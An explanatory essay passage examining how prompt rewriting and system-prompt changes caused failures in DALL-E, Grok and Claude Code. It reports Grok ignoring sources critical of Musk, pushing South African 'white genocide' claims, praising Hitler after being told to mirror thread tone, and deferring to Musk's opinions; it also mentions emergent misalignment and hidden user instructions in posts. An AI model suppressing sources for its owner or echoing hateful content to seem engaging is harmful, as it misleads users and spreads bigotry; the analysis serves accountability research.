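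OpenAI did not say what the technique was, but users soon worked it out. Richard Zhang, a researcher at Adobe, asked DALL-E 2 for "a person holding a sign that says" and left the sentence unfinished. It drew a Black woman whose sign read "BLACK". A similar request for pixel art produced a woman with a sign reading "FEMALE". The image model had apparently treated words added to the end of the request as the text of the sign. A machine-learning researcher at Berkeley told New Scientist that readable words rarely appear in such pictures unless they are in the prompt (*AI art tool DALL-E 2 adds 'black' or 'female'*, 2022). An OpenAI spokesperson then confirmed that the system added a race and gender to "underspecified" requests, weighted by the world's population. This is far better evidence of prompt rewriting than anyone has produced for Gemini, because the added words were visible in the pictures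 and the company confirmed the mechanism.

OpenAI had described its own prompt rewriting by October 2023, four months before Gemini's failure. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before DALL-E 3 received them. In an early trial, most of the people in the pictures had been white, young and female, so OpenAI adjusted the rewriting to specify more diverse people. It did this only for requests it considered "ungrounded", meaning they left the relevant details open. OpenAI tested whether the system modified the requests it should, and measured how race and gender were distributed among them.

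The same document warned that automatic rewriting could change the meaning of a request. OpenAI called one form of this "over-grounding", which meant adding unneeded details. A request about tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes produced an image that included a middle-aged Filipino man and a freckled young white woman among the potato citizens. In another example, adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man.

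OpenAI also compared ways of rewriting prompts, scoring each by how closely it matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted. Tuning ChatGPT's instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0. Adding a second rewriting step, done by a small model trained for the purpose and much like the one Solana described at Google, raised it to 77.1. OpenAI launched with only the tuned instructions because the extra step took time and added complexity. The scores are meaningful only relative to one another, but they show that a company could measure its rewriter's quality before launch and still choose a less accurate version for practical reasons.

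Google could have adopted two practices from this: leaving a request alone when the user had already said who should be in the picture, and testing the rewriter on requests it ought not to change. The first would have preserved the request for a white veterinarian. A measure like OpenAI's 2022 figure of 12 cannot reveal the problem, because every increase in diversity counts as a success, even in a picture of the German army.

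OpenAI's published rule would not have been enough to prevent the same failure, though. A request for a 1943 German soldier states no race or gender, so under the rule's 2022 wording, DALL-E 2 should have added both. OpenAI's documents do not mention an exception for historical subjects. Ars Technica thought that OpenAI had mostly avoided Google's situation by refining its instructions over time, and that its early mistakes had drawn less attention because it was then a small company. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, report that the image generator from Meta, a large company, was also criticized for producing racially diverse Founding Fathers.

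Baum and Villasenor also tested DALL-E 3 in March and April 2024, when they could read its rewritten requests. Trivial differences in wording could determine whether the rewriter added diversity. It changed "a group of rich people" to "a diverse group of elegantly dressed people", but changed "rich people" to a description of a ballroom party that did not mention diversity. Even for "a group of rich people", slightly fewer than half of 20 pictures showed people with a range of skin tones. For "a successful person", all 20 pictures showed someone who appeared to be white, male and young, although the rewritten requests did not mention ethnicity, gender or age. A rewriter can therefore fail to add diversity to the requests it was meant for, as well as change requests it should leave alone.

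Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's intervention "wasn't exactly elegant". He knew the problem from OpenAI and thought it could be solved with a lot of work, but he guessed that Google had not given its staff the resources to do it properly in the time available. If Solana's sources are right, someone had warned Google's team about "overdiversification" before launch.

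### Experiments with diversity instructions

The Gemini case lacks a comparison of the same requests with and without the added words. *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports that comparison for two other image models, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion. The study could not include Gemini because Google had stopped it from generating pictures of people.

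The researchers used a language model to list historical events and groups of participants, then checked these against Wikipedia articles to establish which races or genders had taken part. This produced 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Two people checked a sample of 130 and found about 93% of the labels correct. For each case, the researchers prompted the image model to draw the faces of representative participants, first with no further instruction and then with either a request for people "from diverse gender / racial groups" or a statement that anyone could have the role irrespective of gender, skin colour or race. Software then classified the faces in each picture.

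One of their measures asks, for each of seven racial groups, whether the picture is right to include the group or leave it out. Suppose that all the participants in an event were white, and that the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people. It is right about white people and about the four groups it leaves out, so it scores five out of seven, or 71%. The picture also shows two groups too many, which the researchers count as an excess diversity of two sevenths, or 29%. DALL-E 3 had these averages for race:

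| Instruction added to the request | Groups right | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.9% | 19.0% |
| From diverse racial groups | 56.6% | 28.4% |
| Irrespective of skin colour or race | 56.4% | 31.0% |

The share of groups that Stable Diffusion got right also fell, but by less, from 63.7% to 60.8% or 58.6%, depending on the phrase. Averaged over the two phrases, DALL-E 3's pictures became more diverse in 54.7% of the racial cases. In 63.8% of those, or about 35% of all the racial cases, the pictures also became less accurate.

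The paper's headline figures are an 11.03% fall in accuracy and a 181.66% rise in excess diversity. The second figure is the average of four increases for DALL-E 3, about 50% and 63% for race and over 300% for each of the two gender tests, which started from a very low level. One of the gender results is also identical to Stable Diffusion's on all four measures, which looks like a copying error. The race results are more reliable and large enough to support the argument on their own.

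DALL-E 3 got more than a third of the racial groups wrong even without an added phrase. Some of these errors may come from the classifier, because software that judges race from drawn faces makes mistakes. The baseline may also have included a diversity instruction, because OpenAI's system rewrites requests for DALL-E 3. If so, the experiment measured the effect of adding a second instruction, and the full effect could be larger. The Stable Diffusion results don't have this problem, because the researchers ran that model themselves.

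The experiment shows that a diversity phrase without a historical exception is enough to make pictures of historical groups less accurate. It cannot show that Google used such a phrase, but it makes the rewriting explanation more plausible, because the proposed cause produces the expected kind of error in models unrelated to Google.

Wan and colleagues also tested a remedy in which a language model used Wikipedia passages to add facts about who had taken part in the event to the request, alongside the diversity phrase, before DALL-E 3 drew the image. The share of racial groups that DALL-E 3 got right rose to 68.6% with one phrase and 69.5% with the other, above the 64.9% it reached with no diversity phrase. Prompting the language model to recall the facts from memory or just to think step by step helped less. When told to think step by step, the model in some cases correctly reasoned that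 only men had been present, but its reasoning then turned to ways of adding women anyway.

The remedy supplies historical knowledge that a rule about stated race or gender lacks, but it requires a search and an extra call to a language model for each picture. All 756 cases concerned historical events, so the researchers did not find out whether the same procedure would keep pictures of people walking their dogs as varied as Google wanted.

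## Grok's three prompt failures in 2025

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, blamed the system prompt of its chatbot Grok for three failures in 2025. In February Grok disregarded sources that criticised Musk, in May it brought up South African politics when people asked about baseball, and in July it praised Hitler. xAI has been more open about its chatbot than Google, which did not publish the instructions behind Gemini's pictures. In two of the three Grok cases, the public has seen the text that xAI blamed.

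The May and July failures happened on X, the social network that xAI owns, where anyone can type "@grok" in a post and get a public reply. The bot that writes these replies has its own system prompt. Its input also includes the user's post and the surrounding thread, so X users write much of the text the model responds to.

### February: sources to ignore

xAI released Grok 3, then its most advanced model, in February. Within days, users who asked it who spread the most misinformation found an odd line among its instructions: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported that Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said that an employee had made it in the belief that it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation".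 The employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. Babuschkin added that xAI had reversed the edit as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk had not been involved.

The instruction probably did what its writer wanted, because Grok answers questions like this from search results, and a model that has to ignore every source naming Musk will rarely name him. But Grok also shows users its reasoning, and *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that Grok repeated the instruction when people asked for its "thought process". Babuschkin took this as a sign that "the system is working as it should", since xAI had chosen to leave its prompts open. Many users objected, and VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* reported complaints that xAI was managing its founder's reputation while leaving Grok permissive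 on most other subjects.

In the posts that Fortune and PolitiFact quoted, Babuschkin did not say that xAI required approval for a prompt edit in February. If it did not, the employee broke no rule by failing to ask for confirmation, and the fault lay with the company for letting one person change a public product alone.

Restoring the old prompt at first more or less restored Grok's old answers. Fortune put the same questions to Grok and reported on February 24 that it called Musk a spreader of disinformation, though "not the top dog". By April, Grok no longer repeated its criticism of Musk and Trump in tests described in The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), although xAI said that the prompt was the same. The Decoder suspected further training or an adjustment to the probabilities the model uses to choose its words. New search results could have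 had a similar effect. Babuschkin answered "Good point" when someone asked xAI to be open about these other controls too.

### May: South Africa in unrelated answers

On Wednesday, May 14, users who asked @grok about a baseball player's salary, HBO's name changes or a wrestling match got replies about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Some replies ignored the question, while others answered it first and then changed the subject. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?*, Grok gave a player's statistics before moving on to attacks on farmers. The replies often called the claim "highly debated" and cited South African courts that had rejected it.

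New York Times reporter Aric Toler first documented the pattern, and CNBC reproduced it. The replies stopped within hours and many were deleted, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Late on Thursday, xAI announced that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14. It said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. The statement, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces in full, omits the added text, the name of the person who added it, when it was removed and how it got past review.

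Grok produced a version of the May instruction when the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci asked for it. Platformer warned against trusting that version, and xAI never confirmed it. The instruction is therefore less well documented than the ones that leaked from Bing Chat.

Before xAI's statement, two computer scientists told 404 Media that the system prompt was the likely cause. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that a more careful change to the weights would have taken much longer and affected only relevant questions. A version of Claude that Anthropic released in 2024 weakens his point about relevance. Anthropic had amplified the model's internal representation of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model brought up the bridge whatever the user asked. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech mentioned this precedent, and also the possibility that fine-tuning had made Grok apply a new pattern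 everywhere. The timing is better evidence, because the behaviour appeared and vanished within a day, which is much easier to do by editing a prompt than by changing the weights.

Like the rule that probably caused the errors in Gemini's images, the edit may have lacked a condition, such as "if the user asks about South Africa". Without it, Grok would give the same answer even to a user asking about baseball. xAI withheld the text, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the condition was missing or Grok failed to follow it.

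### Who made the edits

xAI's account of May is believable as far as it goes. The edit embarrassed the company, and someone who wanted to avoid colleagues might well choose 3:15 in the morning. Critics doubted the implied story of a lone offender because of what the edits were for. In February the change protected Musk from criticism. In May it concerned a claim that Musk, who was born in South Africa, had often spread himself, and it came days after the Trump administration had admitted white South Africans as refugees. xAI did not name anyone in either case, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* observed that it had not disclosed what happened to the staff involved.

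A writer for Rolling Stone asked Grok whether Musk was the culprit, and Grok replied that the boss would not need to sneak around. Grok could not know who was responsible, but the argument has some force. An employee acting on what he took to be Musk's wishes would explain the February and May edits at least as well, and would match Babuschkin's remark that the February edit was meant to help. The record of who submitted the May change, and who if anyone approved it, could settle the question, but xAI did not publish it. DiResta's *We're all trying to find the guy who did this* asked companies to disclose when they adjust a model by hand because of the news or an executive's decision. This would cover political edits even when they are authorized.

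### The Holocaust remark

On May 15, the day after the South African replies, Grok wrote that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". It also called the scale of the tragedy undeniable. The figure is not in serious doubt. People soon asked whether the remark was part of the same incident.

It is unclear whether xAI or Grok gave the reported explanation, a "programming error". NDTV's *Elon Musk's chatbot can be non-woke or truthful, not both*, an opinion piece, attributes the phrase to a statement from xAI to the Guardian. The Guardian and TechCrunch headlines that Czopek lists among her sources attribute it to Grok. If the phrase came only from the chatbot, it is no more reliable than Grok's guess about Musk. According to The Decoder, xAI had not clarified by May 19 whether the remark was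 tied to the unauthorized edit. The Decoder suggested that the remark might have been a side effect of the edit, because the text Grok gave Tufekci included an instruction to be skeptical of mainstream accounts.

Grok's regular prompt may be a simpler explanation for its remark about the Holocaust. When xAI published the prompt on May 15, Newsday found these lines in it: "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." Grok applied them to the Holocaust almost word for word when it treated the accepted death toll as something that "mainstream sources" claim. The NDTV piece likewise argued that Grok had behaved exactly as instructed. If so, an approved instruction had an unforeseen effect, and undoing the unauthorized edit would not have removed the cause. By May 21 Grok was answering questions about the Holocaust from standard academic sources, but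 nobody has reported what had changed or published a test of those lines on their own.

### July: two sets of instructions

On July 4 Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Over that weekend the company edited the bot's public prompt, as The Verge reported in *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*. xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that subjective views from the media are biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. xAI also seems to have removed lines that made Grok cautious about posts on X and web search results, according to Wyatt Walls, who tests language models.

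Users soon complained that Grok had moved to the right. In one reply it called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI blamed the new lines in Grok's prompt, though he dated them to Monday, July 7, a day later than The Verge did. One user who saw the reply about Democrats noted that the published prompt had not changed. xAI may have published the edit some time after making it, or something besides the prompt may have already changed.

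At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model writes its reply. The update unintentionally appended eleven old instructions, which xAI called deprecated, to the text the model received. These instructions had stayed in the code until this unrelated change activated them. The site *Groks instructies* reproduces the company's full account.

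The next day Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic claims about surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Several of the worst replies came in threads about a troll account's post mocking children killed in floods in Texas. xAI began deleting posts, and for a time the bot could reply only with images, according to PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). xAI says it disabled the bot at 3:13 PM, sixteen hours after the update.

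In *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*, Lawler stressed that the weekend's edit was separate from the old instructions, and that both differed from the prompt of Grok 4, the new model xAI launched on July 9. Reports of the episode often confuse the edit with the old instructions.

| | "Politically incorrect" lines | Dormant instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | About July 6 | About 11 PM on July 7 |
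| Reason | Deliberate edit | Side effect of a code update |
| In the public prompt | Yes | Not as a set |
| Role according to xAI | Not mentioned | Cause of the failure |

The best evidence on the effect of the public prompt lines comes from a New York Times experiment, which The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* summarises. Reporters sent Grok 41 political questions through xAI's API, using system prompts that xAI had previously used. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May 16 prompt, but under the July 6 prompt it answered that the data linked the left with more incidents. The edits up to July 11 moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, while its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

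So the public lines probably caused much of the political shift that users had noticed. It is harder to say whether they also contributed to the praise of Hitler. Both sets of instructions were in force during the sixteen hours, and their meanings overlap: one told Grok to make politically incorrect claims, and the other told it that it was not afraid to offend "politically correct" people. After the posts, xAI deleted the line permitting politically incorrect claims from Grok 3's prompt. That may have been a precaution, but it suggests that someone at the company did not consider the line harmless. The Times tested political opinions with published prompts, so its experiment cannot show what the old instructions did, alone or combined with the public lines.

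### xAI's ablations

xAI explained itself late on Friday, July 11. It had run "multiple ablations and experiments" on the eleven instructions and found three that were responsible, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted the next day:

- Grok was to "tell it like it is" and not worry about offending "politically correct" people.
- It was to work out a post's tone, context and language and mirror them in its answer.
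- It was to write "just like a human" and be engaging, without repeating information from the post.

xAI claimed three effects. The lines made Grok set aside its "core values" in some circumstances in order to be engaging, so that it could voice unethical opinions. They made it reinforce whatever leanings users had already brought to a thread, including hate speech. And the instruction about tone made it put agreement with earlier posts ahead of a responsible answer or a refusal. Only the last effect is tied to a particular line. xAI attributed the others to the three lines together, although the first plainly concerns the demand to be engaging.

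This is a plausible mechanism for a bot that replies in public threads. A troll posts something vicious, other users answer in the same spirit, and one of them tags @grok. The model then receives the whole exchange along with instructions to match the thread's tone, sound human and not worry about giving offence, and following those instructions would lead it to join in.

The historian Angus Johnston called xAI's account "easily falsified". According to TechCrunch's *xAI and Grok apologize for ‘horrific behavior’* (2025), he pointed to a widely shared case in which Grok had started the antisemitism itself, with no earlier bigotry in the thread and several users arguing against it. If he described the thread correctly, the instruction to reflect a post's tone cannot explain that reply, though the line about giving offence or the pressure to be engaging still could. The example is stronger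 evidence against Musk's preferred explanation, quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*, that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". However, a single thread is unreliable evidence, because users can hide instructions to Grok in their posts that a screenshot does not show.

xAI released almost nothing that would let others check its ablations. It did not give the number of trials, the share of offensive replies with and without each line, the posts it used or the way it judged the answers. It also left out whether removing any one of the three lines had stopped the offensive replies or whether all of them had to go. That matters because removing lines one at a time can mislead. If two lines are each enough to cause a fault, taking out either one leaves the other in place, and both will look innocent. With three lines there are eight combinations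 to test, and sixteen if the weekend's edit counts as a fourth ingredient. xAI did not say whether that edit was present during its tests. Even its quotations are loose: it blames an instruction to "follow the tone and context", words that do not appear in the list it published.

No one outside xAI knows how common the offensive replies were. In *No, Grok, No*, Zvi Mowshowitz conceded that the collected examples were "very obviously" cherry-picked and that Grok was still giving ordinary answers at the time, including some critical of Trump. One person he quotes scanned Grok's replies for ten minutes and found some she disliked, but nothing as bad as the famous ones. If the fault affected only a small share of answers, a convincing ablation would have needed hundreds of replies for each version of the prompt.

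Still, xAI could run the real model with the real instructions, which no outsider could do. It also reported something like a restore-and-compare test. After deleting the old instructions, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the problem and confirmed that the problem was gone. Its account of the trigger is therefore better supported than any explanation of Bing Chat's hostility, although xAI ran the experiment itself and did not publish the results.

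### Doubts about the model

xAI called the cause of the July failure "independent of the underlying language model". As a description of what changed on July 7, this may well be right. The private version of Grok seems to have behaved normally that day, and xAI said that no other service using its models was affected. This is the same kind of clue that pointed Anthropic away from its weights in the Claude Code case.

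The clue depends on both versions of Grok running the same model. Walls suspected that they did not, and that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on X before announcing it. Read sets out Walls's evidence in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* The bot had answered a question about Jeffrey Epstein in the first person, as if it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to consult Musk's opinions. This evidence is weak. A different model on X would explain why only that bot misbehaved, but so would the old instructions, which the company has admitted to.

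Other critics thought a prompt could not have done so much. Read argued that editing a prompt is generally not enough to change a bot's personality so completely, and he suspected new training data as well. In June Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" facts to use in training Grok, and many of the replies were false. Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the line about political incorrectness would not have produced anything similar in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. But he was writing on July 9 about that public line and did not know that the bot had also been told to match the tone of a thread, so his argument does not cover the instructions that xAI later blamed.

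The critics had a possible mechanism, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In experiments, a model trained to give harmful answers in one narrow field, such as writing insecure code, began to give malicious answers on other subjects too, including praise for Nazis. In a related argument about Grok, The American Prospect (2025) said that training a model to be "anti-woke" strengthens its associations with racism and cruelty in general. Neither Mowshowitz nor the magazine could show that xAI had trained Grok in this way before July 8.

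xAI's own first statement leaves the question open. On July 8 it wrote that, thanks to X's users, it could "quickly identify and update the model where training could be improved". Three days later it described the fault as having nothing to do with the model. The earlier sentence may have been boilerplate from someone who did not yet know the cause. It is awkward all the same, because it credits the company with a remedy for a problem that it went on to deny.

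Within days, xAI had deleted the old instructions, removed the "politically incorrect" line, taken steps to block hate speech before Grok's replies appeared, and introduced Grok 4. Any of these changes could have ended the offensive posts, so the fact that the posts stopped does not show which explanation is correct.

The old instructions were probably the trigger, because xAI, which could test them, said so in detail, and the sudden onset fits that explanation. The model itself almost certainly contributed too. None of the eleven lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and a model that refused more readily might have matched the tone of an angry thread without going so far. Measuring the model's contribution would require giving the same eleven lines and the same threads to other models, which xAI did not report doing.

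### The promises of May

After the South African replies, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could review each change. It also promised checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and a 24-hour team to monitor for bad answers that automated systems missed. Grok failed again less than two months after xAI made these promises.

Publishing the prompts let The Verge and Fortune report the weekend's edit before the worst posts were widely known. But the published prompts did not include the text that, by xAI's account, did the most damage. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that the line about offending politically correct people was absent from their history. At least one of the eleven instructions had been public, since Newsday saw the demand to be "extremely skeptical" in May. The dormant set therefore partly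 overlapped with the old public prompt.

Willison noted that xAI updated the published file by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would keep the file current, but they might not have exposed the July instructions, which xAI's code added to the prompt before it reached the model. To see those instructions, readers would have needed the complete text the model received. DiResta had warned in May that publication might be "transparency theater", though the July omission looks more like carelessness, because xAI itself disclosed the missing text within the week. Readers also could not rely on the published file to learn about Grok's unannounced change in November 2025.

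xAI may have kept its promise of review and still not prevented the July failure. The promise covered employees who modify the prompt, but on July 7 somebody changed code instead, and the change added old text to the prompt. xAI did not say who had reviewed the update or whether anyone had looked at the resulting prompt. It described demanding release tests, in which staff try the bot's special system prompt against the range of personalities found on X, but did not say whether the July 7 update had gone through them. Either the update skipped these tests or they failed to provoke behaviour that ordinary users provoked within hours. xAI then promised new "pre-release processes" without describing them.

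Monitoring was the weakest safeguard. The update went live at 11 PM, when monitoring requires a night shift. xAI wrote that it had "observed undesired responses" on the morning of July 8, but the bot stayed on until 3:13 PM, at least three hours later. The company's statement that day described action "since being made aware of the content", which suggests that users had noticed the problem first, as they had in February and May. xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for switching the bot off. Platformer had welcomed the plan for a monitoring team in May, assuming xAI would follow through, but it is not known whether the team existed by July.

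### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Within two days of its launch, Grok 4 showed a different problem. When people asked for its opinion on a contentious subject, it looked up Musk's views. Willison reproduced this by asking for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and cited his stance in its reasoning. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports similar results for abortion and immigration, but not for a question about the best type of mango. If the user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok consulted a range of sources and set out both sides.

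Nobody found an instruction to consult Musk, though the system prompt did tell Grok to look for sources representing all "stakeholders" in a controversy. Willison's best guess was that the model had learned that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI, and had inferred that his opinion could sensibly stand in for its own. That would make the model the main cause and the prompt a contributing one. xAI seemed to agree. In a July 13 comment in the prompt, it wrote that the behaviour was not the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

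In the meantime, xAI changed the prompt, announcing two corrections on July 15. Willison (2025) recorded their wording in *xAI*. One required Grok's responses to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The other addressed how Grok 4 answered when asked for its surname. It had no surname, so it searched the web, found jokes about the previous week's events and answered "MechaHitler". The new line instructed Grok not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even when asked".

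Bing Chat had turned hostile after reading about its own leaked rules, and Grok got its surname in much the same way, by reading news of an earlier failure. Deleting the old instructions could not prevent this, because the jokes were still on the web. Like OpenAI's first response to GPT-4o's flattery, the correction about Musk was a quick instruction meant to override a habit that seems to have come from training. The same day, according to the Times analysis, xAI also restored an earlier prompt that allowed Grok to make politically incorrect claims.

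## Post-mortems from Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies

xAI named the instructions that it blamed for Grok's July failure but published no test results. Anthropic was more forthcoming about Claude Code, a tool with which Claude reads, edits and runs program code for the user. In its post-mortem of April 23, 2026, the company traced the complaints of March and April to three changes. It gave the dates and its reasons, and it quoted the one line of the system prompt that had done damage. The changes also affected two related products, the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

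Of the three changes, only the loss of earlier reasoning was a bug, although The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* calls all three bugs. The lower effort setting and the length limit worked as Anthropic had intended but turned out to be bad ideas.

### The lower effort setting

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, Claude Code ran it at high effort, so the model reasoned at length before acting. For some users, it occasionally reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen, and this used up their allowance. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks and avoided the very long waits. On March 4, Anthropic made medium the default and explained the change in a message inside the program.

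Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic's tests had shown a small drop in performance, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. An average over many tasks can also hide a larger drop on hard ones, and people who use the tool for hard tasks are the most likely to notice.

Anthropic first responded to the complaints by making the effort setting more visible. It added a notice at startup and a selector for the effort level, but most users stayed on medium. On April 7, after more complaints from customers, it restored the higher default. Users had told the company they preferred to start with the more intelligent setting and lower it themselves for simple tasks.

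### The discarded reasoning

The harness normally keeps Claude's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic's servers also keep recently processed text in a temporary cache, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. If a session is idle for long enough, the text drops out of the cache, and the servers have to process the whole conversation again when the user sends another message. In an extreme case, this could mean processing 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), according to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, as reported in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*. On a cheaper plan, that one message would use a large part of the customer's usage limit.

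Anthropic's remedy, introduced on March 26, was meant to delete old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every turn, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, Claude lost even the reasoning for its current step. It kept editing files with less and less record of why it had started. Users saw Claude forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools.

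Each deletion the bug caused also changed the text, so the cached copy no longer matched and the servers had to process the conversation again, which defeated the purpose of the deletions. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints from users whose limits were running out faster than expected.

The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only when someone resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour, which Anthropic called a corner case. Some users did this regularly. Willison had eleven idle sessions of this kind open when he read the post-mortem, and he estimated that he prompted more in old sessions than in new ones. He is a heavy user, but presumably many of the people complaining were too.

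Anthropic's own staff were also using a somewhat different product. An internal-only experiment with message queues and the change in how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which also affected the public version, both made the bug harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

Afterwards Anthropic gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. The reviewer found the bug when it ran on Opus 4.7 with access to all the relevant code, but not when it ran on Opus 4.6. This is a modest result, because Anthropic already knew that the code contained a serious fault and did not report how often the reviewer raises false alarms on good code. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the finding, since it promised to ship the improved reviewer to customers.

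### The length limit

The third change came with a new model, Opus 4.7. Anthropic tried to reduce its wordiness through training, prompting and changes to the display. One new line in the system prompt limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (the steps at which it reads a file or runs a command) and 100 words in a final response, unless the task needed more detail.

Anthropic did not explain how a limit on visible text could make Claude's programming worse. A plausible explanation is that the text Claude writes between steps stays in the conversation, and Claude rereads it at every later step. If Claude notes that two files are inconsistent, it can use that note later, but a 25-word limit may leave no room for the note. Anthropic's statement that wordiness makes Opus 4.7 better at hard problems is consistent with this explanation.

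The line went live with Opus 4.7 on April 16 and also reached people still using Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic removed it four days later.

### Why the causes were hard to separate

According to Anthropic's dates, only two of the three changes were ever active at the same time, for twelve days. From outside, the three had looked like one vague decline, and InfoQ called them overlapping in its headline.

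| Period in 2026 | Lower effort | Discarded reasoning | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to March 26 | Yes | No | No |
| March 26 to April 7 | Yes | Yes | No |
| April 7 to April 10 | No | Yes | No |
| April 10 to April 16 | No | No | No |
| April 16 to April 20 | No | No | Yes |

Those twelve days were enough to mislead people. A programmer who raised the effort setting by hand at the end of March would have found Claude just as forgetful in an old session, and could reasonably have concluded that effort was not the problem. A colleague who always started new sessions would have disagreed. When Anthropic restored high effort on April 7, the change would have looked ineffective to anyone whose sessions were still losing reasoning. Anthropic then added the length limit just as the tool recovered from that problem, and on the same day as it released a new model. Users who switched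 to Opus 4.7 could not tell whether the model or the prompt had caused the worse results. Those who stayed on Opus 4.6 could judge the prompt's effect more easily, since nothing else had changed for them.

Complaints are also a poor way to tell whether a model has got worse, because users can become less satisfied with a model that hasn't changed. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt. They kept only votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes that called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It averaged 17.1% over the whole period. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that voters had judged often in both 2023 and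 2024, going from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The models had not changed, and the rise persisted when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts, so harder prompts do not seem to explain it. The same voters grew stricter over time, though the researchers identified them by network address, which only roughly tracks individual people. In 2024 the stronger model of a pair won a steady share of the decisive votes, so people could still tell a better answer from a worse one, but they had come to expect more.

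A company that receives slightly more complaints each month may therefore have changed nothing. This helps explain why Anthropic could not at first tell the early March reports from ordinary variation. But the drift that Chen and colleagues found was slow. At that rate, dissatisfaction would have grown by less than three points over the period of the Claude Code faults, and it would not have eased when Anthropic reversed a setting. Complaints that start abruptly, describe the same symptom and come with a reproducible example are much better evidence that the company changed something. Anthropic credited users who sent such examples with making the fixes possible.

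### How Anthropic found the 3% drop

Anthropic's original tests were too narrow to catch the harm done by the length limit. During the investigation, Anthropic used a broader set of evaluations and ran more ablations on the system prompt. The broader evaluations alone might have shown that Claude Code had become worse, but not whether the new model or a new line in the prompt was the cause. Ablations with the original tests would probably have missed the decline.

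InfoQ and The Decoder both reported a 3% drop in quality, but Anthropic claimed only a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, describe its tasks or give the number of runs, which matters a great deal for a difference this small. It also did not say whether 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the earlier score. Elsewhere in the post-mortem, Anthropic called the line's effect on intelligence "outsized", which is hard to reconcile with a 3% drop unless the loss was concentrated in a few tasks.

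Anthropic also wrote that the length limit had caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". An ablation measures the effect of a line while the lines around it stay in place. If two instructions were harmful only together, removing either would have helped, and Anthropic may have attributed to the length limit alone a harm that both caused.

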